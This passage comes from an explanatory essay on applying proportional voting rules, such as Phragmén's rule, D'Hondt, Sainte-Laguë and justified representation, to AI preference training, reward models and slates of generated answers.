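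Taking turns can also stop a loss from recurring. India reserves fixed proportions of public jobs for certain groups. *Rosters and Connected Apportionments* (2025) explains that because posts arise a few at a time, the groups take turns according to a list called a roster. According to Peking University HSBC Business School's summary of the same work, the existing roster makes groups with smaller quotas wait longer, but one based on Sainte-Laguë's method would remove this bias. A model could also follow a roster, but it would need the same shared count as cumulative rounding, while independent sampling needs no memory.

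## How can a minority get its share across many prompts?

A roster works when the same question keeps coming up, but in preference training the prompts differ, and people who agree on one may disagree on the next. In Peters's emoji example, the 40 per cent of raters who enjoy emojis lose every vote to the 60 per cent who dislike them.

Peters's objection applies to a 2024 proposal by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, in which a voting rule combines several raters' rankings of the responses to each prompt. The rule has no record of who lost the previous votes. A more sophisticated voting rule would have the same problem if it follows the majority when there are only two responses.

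A developer could instead follow one randomly chosen rater on each prompt. Emojis would then win 40 per cent of the time on average, but a response that nearly everyone accepts could lose to one person's favourite. A rule that takes earlier choices into account can select compromises and still give each group its turn.

### Sharing the cost of each decision

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2026) studies decisions that a fixed set of voters makes in rounds. In each round, every voter approves some of the options, and a voting rule picks one. The options can change from round to round. In preference training, each round is a prompt, the options are candidate responses and the voters are raters.

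One of their rules goes back to Edvard Phragmén, who proposed it for Swedish parliamentary elections in 1894. Each decision adds one unit of load, which the winning option's supporters share. A voter's *load* is the total that voter has taken on so far. For each option, the rule finds the lowest level at which its supporters could take on the new unit without anyone who takes a share ending up above that level. If all of them take a share, the level is their total existing load plus one, divided by their number. The option with the lowest level wins.

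Suppose six raters dislike emojis and four like them. On the first prompt, a response without emojis would give each of its supporters a load of 1/6, and one with emojis would give each of its supporters a load of 1/4, so the response without emojis wins. On the second, the six would rise to 2/6 but the four only to 1/4, so the response with emojis wins. The six win the third prompt. The fourth is a tie, and whichever group loses the tie-break wins the fifth. The six have then won three prompts and the four have won two, all ten raters have a load of 1/2, and the pattern repeats. When the members of each group always vote alike, as here, the rule gives the same totals as D'Hondt's method.

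Peters gives a case with less tidy groups. Four raters approve these kinds of response on four prompts:

| | Prompts 1 and 2 | Prompts 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | a, b | a, b |
| Rater 2 | a, c | a, c |
| Rater 3 | d | e |
| Rater 4 | d | f |

Counting approvals on each prompt, with ties going to a, selects a all four times. Phragmén's rule selects a, d, a and f:

| Prompt | Level for a | Level for d | Level for e or f | Winner | Loads of raters 1 to 4 afterwards |
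|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | a (tie) | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | – | d | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 1.5 | a | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | f (tie) | 1, 1, 0.5, 1.5 |

A supporter whose load is already high takes on none of the new load. If all four raters approved the same response on a fifth prompt, raters 1 to 3 would split the new load and rise to 1.17 each, while rater 4 would stay at 1.5.

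The rule also rewards compromise. If the six raters who dislike emojis don't mind them in a birthday message, all ten approve the version with emojis. If this were the first prompt, that version would cost each rater only 1/10, so it would beat a version that only the six approve, which would cost each of them 1/6.

### What a group can claim

Chandak and colleagues prove that Phragmén's rule satisfies *proportional justified representation*. For example, if 30 per cent of voters all approve at least one common option in every round, then at least 30 per cent of the decisions, rounded down to a whole number, are each approved by at least one member of the group. The guarantee covers every possible set of voters, so nobody has to define the groups in advance.

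The proof adds up the raters' loads. Suppose 30 of 100 raters agree on every one of 100 prompts, but only 29 of the winning responses please any of them. Together, these 30 raters carry at most 29 units of load, so their common choice would always have a level of at most (29 + 1)/30, which is 1. Any response that beats it must have a level of 1 or less, so the other 70 raters can carry at most 70 units from such responses. But 71 prompts went against the group, and their winning responses add 71 units, which is a contradiction.

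A group with a share p of the voters that agrees on k prompts can claim p times k decisions, rounded down. A group of 30 per cent can therefore claim 15 decisions if it agrees on 50 prompts, three if it agrees on ten, and none if it agrees on three. The decisions that please it can fall on any prompt, including those where its members disagree. Chandak and colleagues also show that if the guarantee covered groups even slightly smaller than the required size, no sequence of decisions could satisfy it in some cases.

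The guarantee counts a decision as a success for a group if any member approves of it, so each member may still approve of few decisions. AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), a summary by Chandak and Goel, describes five friends who choose an activity each week for five weeks. Three of them always approve of movies. The other two agree on an amusement park, but only in the first three weeks. The three can claim three decisions. The two can claim 40 per cent of the three weeks when they agree, which rounds down to one decision. The sequence of movies, karaoke, pool, golf and bowling meets both claims, although none of the three movie fans approves of more than two of the activities.

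A stricter version requires at least one member to personally approve the full number of decisions. No rule that decides round by round can always achieve this for groups that agree only some of the time. Proportional Approval Voting can, but it needs all the votes in advance. It counts a voter's first approved decision as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and picks the sequence of decisions with the highest total. A developer could use it on a finished set of ratings, but not in a system that handles prompts as they arrive.

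### The Moral Machine experiment

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should injure when it cannot spare everyone. They chose this data because earlier researchers had used it, and they don't recommend settling such questions by vote.

Each respondent had judged only about 13 pairs of outcomes, too few to model one person's views, so the researchers treated each of 197 countries as a single voter. For each country they fitted a model that predicts which outcome the country prefers by weighting features such as the number of children. They also fitted one pooled model to 100 judgements from each country. The country models predicted 70.06 per cent of unseen judgements correctly and the pooled model 71.10 per cent, according to the first version of the work (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023).

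In one test, there were 100 rounds with 100 outcomes each, drawn from the 500 on which the country models disagreed most. Each country approved its favourite. The majoritarian rule was approval voting, which here selects the outcome that most countries rank first. (Peters's later summary describes it as Borda-style voting, but the experiment did not use the Borda rule.)

The table compares the figures Peters presented in 2024 with those in the 2026 journal version. Utility measures how well the decisions suit a country, and the lower-quartile figure is the utility of the country a quarter of the way up from the least satisfied. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when all countries have the same utility.

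| Rule | Average utility, 2024 / 2026 | Lower quartile, 2024 / 2026 | Gini, 2024 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phragmén | 0.49 / 0.75 | 0.09 / 0.38 | 0.18 / 0.15 |
| Proportional Approval Voting | 0.51 / 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.39 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
| Approval voting | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.03 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.16 |
| Pooled model | 0.58 / 0.83 | 0.03 / 0.36 | 0.35 / 0.17 |
| Countries take turns | – / 0.48 | – / 0.21 | – / 0.18 |

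In both sets of figures, the pooled model's results are almost identical to those of approval voting. In the 2026 version the two made the same decision in 87 per cent of rounds, while the pooled model matched the proportional rules in only 61 to 76 per cent. Equal amounts of data from every country therefore did not make the pooled model proportional.

The evidence that proportional rules reduce inequality is weaker. Chandak and colleagues still call the Gini coefficients of proportional rules "much smaller" in 2026, but the difference has shrunk to one or two hundredths. On randomly chosen outcomes, where the countries mostly agreed, every rule except taking turns did about equally well. Taking turns resembles following a random rater, and its average utility was low because it ignores compromises.

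Treating countries as voters also changes who counts as a minority. Small and large countries have equal weight, and a country's model may not represent a minority within that country.

Ballot records avoid this problem because they show how individuals voted on many issues at once. Chandak and colleagues used records from 41 voting districts in Shasta County, California, which averaged 32 issues each. Under the usual method, in which the most popular option wins each contest, the average voter got their preferred result on 60 per cent of issues, and voters at the lower quartile on 25 per cent. Under Phragmén's rule, the figures were 55 and 34 per cent. Under Proportional Approval Voting, they were 58 and 34 per cent, so voters at the lower quartile gained nine points over the usual method while the average fell by only two.

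### One scoring rule for every prompt

A trained reward model scores every response with the same formula and keeps no record of earlier decisions, so it cannot alternate between groups' preferences. Some developers fit a separate formula for each person or group and then average the weights. Feffer et al. (2023) report in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that this averaging gives a minority less than its share of the disputed cases, and that the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge.

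In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer way to combine formulas that rank items by a weighted sum of their features. They call a combined formula proportional if, in the long run, it orders at least a share p_i of all pairs of items as group i would.

Suppose the features are the number of emojis and the length of a response. The 60 per cent give emojis a weight of −1, the 40 per cent give them +1, and neither group cares about length. The average weight on emojis is −0.2. Since only the sign affects the ranking, every pair of responses is ranked as the majority prefers.

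Baharav and colleagues instead treat each set of weights as an arrow and use the *angular mean*, the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to the groups' arrows, weighted by group size. The two arrows here are 180 degrees apart. If x is the angle from the majority's arrow, the sum is

0.6x² + 0.4(180 − x)²,

which is smallest at x = 72. The combined arrow is then 108 degrees from the minority's.

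If the differences between items are equally likely to point in any direction, two rules disagree on a fraction of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The majority therefore agrees with the combined rule on 60 per cent of pairs and the minority on 40 per cent. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the angular mean gives every group at least its share.

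In the example, an arrow at 72 degrees gives emojis a weight of −0.31 and length a weight of either 0.95 or −0.95. The combined rule would therefore rank responses mainly by a feature that neither group cares about, and agree with each group partly by accident. Although its agreement is proportional, neither group would recognise the ranking as a compromise. The proportional standard is also easy to meet for small groups, because a random ranking agrees with everyone on about half of all pairs.

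Baharav and colleagues tested five methods on people's learned weights for the Moral Machine, kidney exchange and food donations. People's views were so similar that all five did about equally well. When the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most, the worst-off person in the Moral Machine data got 0.4 times a proportional share under the ordinary average and 1.9 times under the angular mean.

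Two methods that hold a new vote on every batch of items did better. The Borda rule reached 4.5 times the share, and a version that reduces people's weight after they have influenced a choice reached 30 times. These multiples look large because each of the 137 people has a share of less than 1 per cent. In samples with even sharper divisions, Borda often fell below a proportional share, while the angular mean and the reweighted version of Borda did not. A fixed formula can therefore protect minorities better than a simple average, but a rule that adapts to each batch does better still.

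### Choosing a statement token by token

The same problem of balancing groups over many decisions arises within a single reply if several models vote on each token. Peters proposes using Phragmén's rule for this, but models with little weight can then lose the vote in the middle of a sentence. Voting on each token is also hard in practice, because models from different companies divide text into different tokens and running ten models costs at least ten times as much as running one.

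Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, avoid broken sentences by evaluating complete statements before choosing any tokens. A language model represents each person, and a statement's value to that person is the probability that the person's model would write it. Their example has one supporter of solar power and one of nuclear power:

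| Statement | Value to solar supporter | Value to nuclear supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Their method finds the lottery over statements that maximises the product of everyone's expected values. Here it always picks the diverse portfolio, which is the best statement for both people. Without that option, the lottery would choose solar 31 per cent of the time and nuclear 69 per cent. Nuclear gets more because the solar supporter values it more than the nuclear supporter values solar.

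The method then turns the lottery into token probabilities. At each step, the probability of a token is the total probability of the statements that continue with it, divided by the total for all statements that share the text so far. Sampling tokens this way reproduces the lottery exactly, so the model can finish a minority's statement once it has started one.

The resulting lottery is in the *core*, which means that no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make some members better off and none worse off. In particular, each of n people gets at least 1/n of the value they place on their favorite statement.

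Finding the lottery requires a list of all the candidate statements, which becomes impossible as statements get longer. With three possible tokens at each step, there are 81 statements of four tokens but about 7 × 10^23 of fifty. To produce a single statement, Blair and Larson instead search for one that is as good as possible for the least satisfied person. In their tests, the least satisfied person did better with this method than with several alternatives, including the Habermas Machine, which generates whole statements and then holds a vote. This aim is not proportional, though, because it gives one dissenter as much weight as 99 people who agree.

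### From proportional labels to a trained model

Phragmén's rule needs data that identify each rater across prompts, and it assumes that the same people vote on every prompt. But each rater can judge only a small fraction of the prompts, so developers would have to predict the missing votes or merge similar raters, as the Moral Machine experiment did with countries.

Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who expects a response to win anyway can withhold approval so that the win doesn't reduce their influence over later decisions. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule for such decisions can fully prevent raters from gaining by misreporting.

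Even perfectly proportional labels may not produce a proportional model. Peters warns that the proportions could disappear when developers fit the reward model or during reinforcement learning, and the training formula from earlier sections shows how. Suppose Phragmén's rule labels 600 prompts against emojis and 400 in favour. Its choices depend on the raters' loads, which aren't included in the prompts, so the reward model can learn that emojis win 40 per cent of the time but not on which prompts. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the optimal policy would use emojis in 1.7 per cent of replies.

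The raters' original comparisons already contained the same 60 to 40 split, so in this example proportional labels would improve on majority labels, which never favour emojis, but not on the raw data. This follows from the formula, and a training experiment could test it.

The labels would carry more information if the groups cared about different prompts. If the majority accepts emojis in birthday messages, Phragmén's rule would favour emojis in those messages, and the reward model could learn that pattern. An objective that preserves shares, such as one with an entropy term weighted at 1, would also keep emojis at about 40 per cent, provided the reward model had learned the split correctly.

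Developers could also hold the vote after training, with preference models choosing among candidate replies in place of the raters. Reward-model fitting and reinforcement learning would then not need to preserve the proportions, but the service would have to run many models for each reply and, as with cumulative rounding, keep one record across all conversations.

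## How should a set of answers represent overlapping groups?

A slate shows the same reader several answers, whereas votes on successive prompts produce one answer at a time. A person may support more than one answer on the slate, but cannot express that with a single party vote. Researchers therefore use *approval ballots*, on which each person marks every answer they support. A *slate rule* then uses all the ballots to pick h answers.

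### What slate rules do when groups are separate

Brill and colleagues examined the simplest case, in which each person supports all of one group's answers and no others. In this case, choosing a slate is the same task as dividing seats among parties, so every slate rule corresponds to a seat method.

Suppose 140 people answer the survey on income inequality. A has 77 supporters, B 28, C 21 and D 14, and each group has many possible answers that only its own members support. The slate has seven places. Under Proportional Approval Voting, with its weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a fifth answer for A adds 77/5 = 15.4 points, while a first answer for D adds only 14, so the slate is (5,1,1,0). These numbers are also the quotients in D'Hondt's method, and Brill and colleagues prove that Proportional Approval Voting and D'Hondt always agree when groups are separate.

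*Monroe's rule* requires every answer to represent the same number of people, here 20, and chooses the slate that matches the most people with an answer they support. With (5,1,1,0), it can match all 77 of A's supporters and 20 each from B and C, for a total of 117. With (4,1,1,1), it can also match D's 14 supporters, for a total of 131, the most any slate can match. Brill and colleagues prove that Monroe's rule gives the same result as Hamilton's method whenever the number of people is a multiple of the number of places.

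Other slate rules correspond to other seat methods:

| Slate rule | How it chooses | Seat method for separate groups | Seven places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Most supporters | All seats to the largest group | (7,0,0,0) |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | D'Hondt | (5,1,1,0) |
| Phragmén's rule | Smallest maximum load on any person | D'Hondt | (5,1,1,0) |
| Phragmén's variance rule | Most even spread of loads | Sainte-Laguë | (4,1,1,1) |
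| Sainte-Laguë approval voting | Weights 1, 1/3, 1/5, ... | Sainte-Laguë | (4,1,1,1) |
| Monroe's rule | Most people matched, equal numbers per answer | Hamilton | (4,1,1,1) |
| Adams approval voting | Most people with at least one answer, then weights 1, 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | Adams | (3,2,1,1) |

The weights are the reciprocals of a divisor method's divisors. According to the survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), this correspondence extends to divisor methods in general. Adams's method needs a separate first stage because its first divisor is zero.

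A slate rule has the strengths and faults of the seat method it is based on. Proportional Approval Voting has D'Hondt's bias, so with these four groups it gives A 0.6 places too many on average. Monroe's rule doesn't have that bias, but like Hamilton's method it has the Alabama paradox, in which a group can lose an answer when the slate grows.

A developer can also choose weights that favour small groups. Brill and colleagues show that with the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, each group receives at least its share of places in proportion to the square root of its size, rounded down. In the survey, these weights give (3,2,1,1). Setting the first few weights to zero disadvantages small groups by creating an electoral threshold.

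### When people support several answers

Overlap can lead a slate rule to treat two groups of the same size very differently. Baychkov, Lackner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Lower Quota*, placed 100 simulated voters on a map in two clusters of 50. Ten candidates lay near one cluster and 90 near the other, and every voter supported the ten nearest candidates. Members of the first cluster therefore all supported the same ten, while members of the second supported different selections. For a slate of ten, each cluster's quota is five. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, the second cluster received:

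| Slate rule | Places for the cluster with scattered support |
|---|---|
| Method of Equal Shares | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| Phragmén's rule | 3.4 |
| Proportional Approval Voting | 3.5 |
| Sainte-Laguë approval voting | 4.9 |
| Adams approval voting | 7.5 |

The Method of Equal Shares gives everyone the same budget to spend on candidates they support, and its result depends on how it fills any places left at the end. The rules related to D'Hondt's method treat the second cluster as many small groups, which D'Hondt's method is biased against. Under these rules, a view can lose places in a slate of statements simply because its supporters prefer different wordings of it. Adams approval voting also splits the cluster this way, but it favours small groups.

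Answers that appeal to several groups raise another question, namely whose place they fill. Djukanović (2017), in *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting*, divides each chosen answer equally among its supporters. If ten people support an answer, each of them then holds a tenth of a place. The next place goes to the answer with the largest value of

supporters / (2 × places its supporters already hold + 1).

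This is Sainte-Laguë's quotient, except that the number of places can now be a fraction.

Dang and Croft faced the same problem when they used Sainte-Laguë's method to diversify search results. In their "java" example, suppose 90 of 100 users want pages about the programming language and 10 want pages about the island. If no page satisfies both groups, Sainte-Laguë's method puts the first page about the island fifth or sixth, because of a tie. If there is also a page that explains how the language got its name and satisfies all 100 users, Djukanović's rule puts it first and counts it as nine tenths of a programming result and one tenth of an island result. The first page only about the island then comes sixth or seventh.

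This way of counting can exclude a popular answer because some of its supporters already have another answer they support. Suppose ten people support only X, one supports X and Y, and nine support Y and Z. Djukanović's rule fills two places with X and Z. But everyone who supports Z also supports Y, so X and Y would suit everyone at least as well. The rule rejects Y because the one person who supports both X and Y already holds part of X. Djukanović proposes a correction that compares two answers using only the people who support exactly one of them.

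### What justified representation guarantees

With overlapping support there is no list of groups whose quotas one can check. *Justified representation* instead gives a claim to every set of people who are numerous enough and agree enough. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, set out seven versions, of which these are the main ones:

| Version | Who has a claim | What the slate must provide |
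|---|---|---|
| Justified | 1/h of the people, who all support some common answer | At least one member supports an answer on the slate |
| Proportional justified | ℓ/h of the people, who all support the same ℓ answers | The members between them support at least ℓ answers on the slate |
| Extended justified (EJR) | As above | One member supports at least ℓ answers on the slate |
| EJR+ | ℓ/h of the people, who all support one answer that is not on the slate | As above |
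| Full justified | t/h of the people, who each support at least ℓ of the same t answers | As above |

Proportional Approval Voting satisfies EJR+, a stronger form of extended justified representation. Phragmén's rule satisfies proportional justified representation but can fail the extended version. Only one known rule satisfies full justified representation, and nobody has found a fast way to compute it.

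These guarantees are strong when preferences overlap in complicated ways but much weaker when groups are separate. Brill and colleagues prove that, for separate groups, proportional justified representation implies lower quota, meaning that each group gets at least its quota rounded down. Baychkov and colleagues note that EJR+ is equivalent to lower quota in this case. A group smaller than 1/h of the population has a quota below 1, which rounds down to 0, so it is not guaranteed a place.

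The guarantees also don't determine who gets the remaining places. With seven places, the survey's quotas are 3.85, 1.4, 1.05 and 0.7, and rounding them down fills only five places. The slates (5,1,1,0), (3,3,1,0) and (3,1,1,2) all satisfy EJR+, although the first gives A more than its quota rounded up and the last gives D twice as many answers as C. With five places, even (4,1,0,0) satisfies it. The supporters of C and D make up a quarter of the population, enough to claim one of the five places if they shared an answer, but because they don't, they can get nothing.

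### Limits on over-representation

Baychkov and colleagues looked for a guarantee against giving groups too many answers. A ban on exceeding upper quota doesn't work, because sometimes every full slate exceeds it for some group. Suppose one person supports three answers, a second supports three others and a third supports only a seventh. For a slate of six, each person's quota is two. The slate leaves out only one of the seven answers, so at least one of the first two people gets three.

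Their *justified upper quota* forbids only excesses that a swap could fix. The swap removes an answer whose supporters all have more answers than their quota rounded up, and adds one for a set of people who would stay within theirs. In the survey, (5,1,1,0) violates this requirement because D could take A's fifth place. Among rules that choose slates by weights, in one or more stages, only Adams approval voting and its tie-breaking variants satisfy it. Proportional Approval Voting, Phragmén's rule, the Method of Equal Shares and every other established rule they tested can violate it. They also propose a fast new rule that starts with all the answers and repeatedly removes the least supported one whose supporters are all over-represented.

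*Justified near quota* limits both over-representation and under-representation. When groups don't overlap, a slate fails this condition if moving one place from one group to another would bring both closer to their quotas. Sainte-Laguë approval voting is the only weight-based rule that satisfies the condition, apart from tie-breaking variants.

Neither limit alone protects everyone. If ten places are to be filled for a majority of 60 per cent and forty separate groups of 1 per cent each, the majority's quota is 6 and each small group's is 0.1. Proportional Approval Voting and Sainte-Laguë approval voting both give the majority all ten places. EJR+ allows this because no small group is large enough to be entitled to a place, and near quota allows it because raising a small group from zero places to one would take it further from 0.1. Upper quota forbids it, but Adams approval voting, which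 respects upper quota, gives the majority only one place and nine of the small groups one each. Monroe's rule gives the majority six places and four of the small groups one each.

For separate groups, Hamilton's method satisfies lower, near and upper quota together, so Monroe's rule does too. When groups overlap, no one yet knows whether a full slate can always combine even two of the three guarantees. Baychkov and colleagues prove that all three are possible if the slate may have empty places. In the survey, their rule would fill five of the seven places, as (3,1,1,0), which removes A's surplus but still gives D no answer.

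### A smaller threshold for a claim

The share 1/h is the *Hare quota*. Casey and Elkind replace it with the smaller *Droop quota*, under which a group can claim ℓ places if its share is more than ℓ/(h + 1). No general guarantee can use a lower threshold, because h + 1 groups of equal size cannot each get one of h places.

The difference between the two quotas is largest for short slates. For a single answer, the Hare version of justified representation applies only if everyone supports the same answer, while the Droop version applies whenever a majority does. In the survey, C can claim a place on a slate of six under the Droop quota but needs a slate of seven under the Hare quota. D needs a slate of ten under both. Even the lower Droop quota requires more than a tenth of the people for a slate of nine, and D has exactly a tenth.

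Lowering the threshold also helps the largest group. With seven places, A's guarantee rises from three to four, while B and C are still guaranteed one each and D none. Only one place is left over, so (3,1,1,2) is no longer allowed, but (5,1,1,0) still is.

Proportional Approval Voting meets the stricter Droop version of EJR, and Phragmén's rule meets the Droop version of proportional justified representation. Monroe's rule does not, but a version in which each answer represents 1/(h + 1) of the people does when the numbers divide evenly.

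Casey and Elkind measured how much stricter the Droop versions are, using simulated ballots from 500 voters for 50 candidates. They chose 500 voters because the two quotas for ten places are then 50 and 46 people, whereas with 100 voters both are ten. Randomly chosen slates of ten usually satisfied basic justified representation under both quotas, so it is a weak test. They satisfied EJR+ much less often, and its Droop version least often.

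### Slates that a language model writes

All these rules choose from a fixed list, but a language model can write new answers that suit people better. An earlier paper also called *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to predict how highly a given person would rate a statement, and to write statements that a large enough part of a group would rate highly. The procedure fills one place at a time. It looks for the statement that best suits 1/h of all the people, drawn from those not yet assigned one, then assigns it to them and continues with the rest.

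If the model performed both tasks perfectly, the slate would satisfy *balanced justified representation*. Under this guarantee, each person is assigned to one statement, with the same number of people per statement. There is then no possible statement that a group of at least 1/h of the people would all rate above some level while all rating their assigned statements below it. Possible statements include everything anyone could write, even if the model never produced it.

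Fish and colleagues want each statement to express a complete viewpoint. They rejected guarantees that count partial agreement with several statements, because these would lead to vague, inoffensive slates. Their guarantee prevents nine people and one dissenter from getting equal space, a result that Boehmer and colleagues consider misleading.

It does not protect groups below the threshold, though. Suppose the slate for the 140 people is (5,1,1,0). A's five statements have room for 100 people, but A has only 77 supporters, so 23 people have to accept a statement they don't support: eight supporters of B, one of C and all 14 of D. No 20 of them share an answer, so the slate satisfies the guarantee. For separate groups, then, balanced justified representation is also the same as lower quota.

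Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents and produced five statements, then recruited another 100 residents to rate them. After they matched the new participants to the statements in equal groups, 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one rated it below "well", the midpoint of the scale. Because the groups had to be equal, such ratings would be unlikely if one statement suited most people and the others suited few. But the test could not show whether a view held by a tenth of residents was missing, since a set of five statements guarantees a place only to views held by at least a fifth.

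Under the word limit that Boehmer and colleagues use, a statement that takes up a tenth of the words needs the support of at least a tenth of the people. Their procedure first looks for statements that enough people would give the highest rating, and accepts lower ratings only when it finds no more. On a slate of 100 words, D's supporters could claim a statement of up to ten words, although they could not claim one of five equal places. This reduces the disadvantage of small groups with simple views, but a small group whose view needs a long explanation still cannot claim enough words for it.

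They also allow for mistakes by the model, which may misjudge people's ratings or miss the best statement. One such mistake is that GPT-4o often writes fewer words than it is allowed. With such mistakes, the guarantee weakens gradually, so that only larger groups, or groups with a clearly better alternative, can object. On four sets of opinions, from drug reviews and an online consultation about city improvements, their system scored better than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality.

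### Which simulated people should answer?

Writing statements this way takes many calls to a model, which is too slow for a chatbot that has to reply at once. *Simulation-augmented generation* instead keeps a pool of simulated people, asks a few of them to answer each prompt, and combines their replies into one answer. Kraiczy and colleagues study how to choose these few people so that they represent the pool.

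A small, inexpensive model first predicts where each simulated person's reply would fall on a map of viewpoints. People are more likely to agree with replies close to their own on this map. Each person receives one unit of money, and a place costs 1/h of the total. The procedure then draws a growing circle around each predicted reply. As soon as the people inside a circle can together afford a place, they pay for it and the person at the centre gets it. Only the people who get places then write replies.

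The usual alternative is *k-means clustering*, which divides points into h compact clusters and selects the person nearest each centre. This covers different positions but doesn't account for how many people hold them. If four of six people hold one view and the other two each hold a different one, k-means gives each view one of three places, although the four are two thirds of the people and are entitled to two.

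Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on political questions, with simulations of 310 Americans who had discussed campus protests on Remesh, a platform for group discussions. They also tested it on personal advice, with simulated users of a Reddit forum. For every slate length from three to ten, their method satisfied a version of proportional justified representation more often than k-means or random choice did. All three methods did worse as slates grew longer. Kraiczy and colleagues suspect this is because longer slates entitle smaller groups to representation, and smaller groups are more sensitive to prediction errors. The tests measured how well a slate represents the simulated people, not the real people they imitate, and did not include the step that combines the replies.

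In one example, the procedure had four places to fill, and about 80 per cent of the simulated Americans agreed that pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors. The dissenters were fewer than a quarter, so the standard did not guarantee them a place. The new method passed the test, while k-means and random choice failed because they included dissenters and left too few places for the large cluster of those who agreed. Yet a fifth of the population has a quota of 0.8 of a place, and with only two groups, Hamilton's and Sainte-Laguë's methods would both give the dissenters one of the four places.

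The threshold rises further if the pool is only a sample of the population. Kraiczy and colleagues calculate that about 9,000 simulated people would be enough to represent 8 billion with a slate of ten. That figure allows an error of 3 percentage points in group size, so a group would need 13 per cent of the population, rather than 10, to be sure of a place. The guarantee also allows the chosen replies to be further from the group's views.

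### Comparing selection rules on real opinions

People who run online consultations often need to pick a few of the participants' own comments for a report. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several ways of doing this, using Remesh discussions about protests. Each of the six questions had between 105 and 307 participants. They had voted on only a few of one another's comments, so a model had filled in the missing votes. The comparison concentrated on two controversial questions, where more than 20 per cent of participants approved none of five randomly chosen comments.

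On these questions, choosing the most approved comments left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, or more. Popular comments tend to have the same supporters, so adding another one represents few new people. *Bridging*, which means selecting for approval from every political group, left fewer people unrepresented. Rules based on justified representation left fewer still on very short slates, and the comments selected this way had about as much approval across political groups as the most popular ones.

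Hafid and colleagues' rule combines balanced justified representation with a preference for comments that have different supporters. With slates of two or three comments, it generally left the fewest people unrepresented. On somewhat longer slates, a rule based only on variety sometimes did better than the standard rules for justified representation. The rules based on balanced representation select each slate length from scratch, so a comment on a short slate may be missing from a longer one, which would be a problem for readers who can extend the list.

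The results also held on data from a British citizens' assembly where participants had voted on every comment. But the main score counts a person as represented if they approve at least one comment on the slate, so it measures coverage rather than proportionality. In the survey on income inequality, a slate with one answer for each of the four groups would get a perfect score, even though it gives the 10 per cent who chose D as much space as the 55 per cent who chose A.

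## Who counts as a group, and can groups gain by splitting or merging?

A slate with one answer for each of the four groups covers everyone only because the survey on income inequality offered four options. If it had listed a national and a regional minimum wage separately, A's supporters would have formed two groups, and the same standard would have required five answers. A parliament can take its list of groups as given because parties register before an election, but a developer has to draw up the list, and changing the list can change the result even when nobody changes their mind.

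### Two small views, apart and together

Suppose a developer files C, a universal basic income (15 per cent), and D, lower taxes on the wealthy (10 per cent), under one heading, "changes to taxes and benefits". The combined group has 25 per cent. On a slate of four, the allocations are:

| Method | Four groups (A, B, C, D) | Three groups (A, B, C + D) | Answers for C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|
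| D'Hondt | (3,1,0,0) | (2,1,1) | 0, then 1 |
| Sainte-Laguë | (2,1,1,0) | (2,1,1) | 1, then 1 |
| Adams | (1,1,1,1) | (2,1,1) | 2, then 1 |

Merging helps C and D under D'Hondt's method because the method rounds down. At 18 percentage points per answer, C's quotient is 0.83 and D's is 0.56, so neither gets an answer alone, but their combined quotient of 1.39 gives them one. The slate then has five answers, so the divisor has to rise, and A loses its third answer. Adams's method rounds up, so merging leaves C and D with fewer answers. At 55 points per answer, C's 0.27 and D's 0.18 each round up to one answer, but so does their combined 0.45.

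Groups never lose seats by merging under D'Hondt. Their combined quotient, rounded down, gives as many seats as their separate quotients did, or one more. If it gives one more, the total is one too high, and raising the divisor takes a seat from some group. At worst, the merged group loses the seat it just gained. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016) derives from this that a party with a majority of the votes always gets at least half the seats. Even if all its rivals merged, they would have fewer votes than it and so could not win more than half.

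Janson calculated the average effect from the seat-bias formula. When groups i and j merge, their combined number of seats changes on average by

(c − 1/2)(1 − p_i − p_j).

On average, merging gains C and D 0.375 of an answer under D'Hondt, loses them 0.375 under Adams and makes no difference under Sainte-Laguë. Under Sainte-Laguë, the effect still varies with the size of the slate. In the survey, merging gives C and D an extra answer on slates of two and three, and takes one away on slates of 17 and 18. Hamilton's method is also neutral on average.

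The formula depends on the rival groups' total share, not their number, as *Seat Allocation and Seat Bias under the Jefferson–D'Hondt Method* also points out. By the same formula, if the developer divides A's supporters between a national and a regional minimum wage, those supporters lose an average of 0.225 of an answer under D'Hondt, whether or not the two parts are equal.

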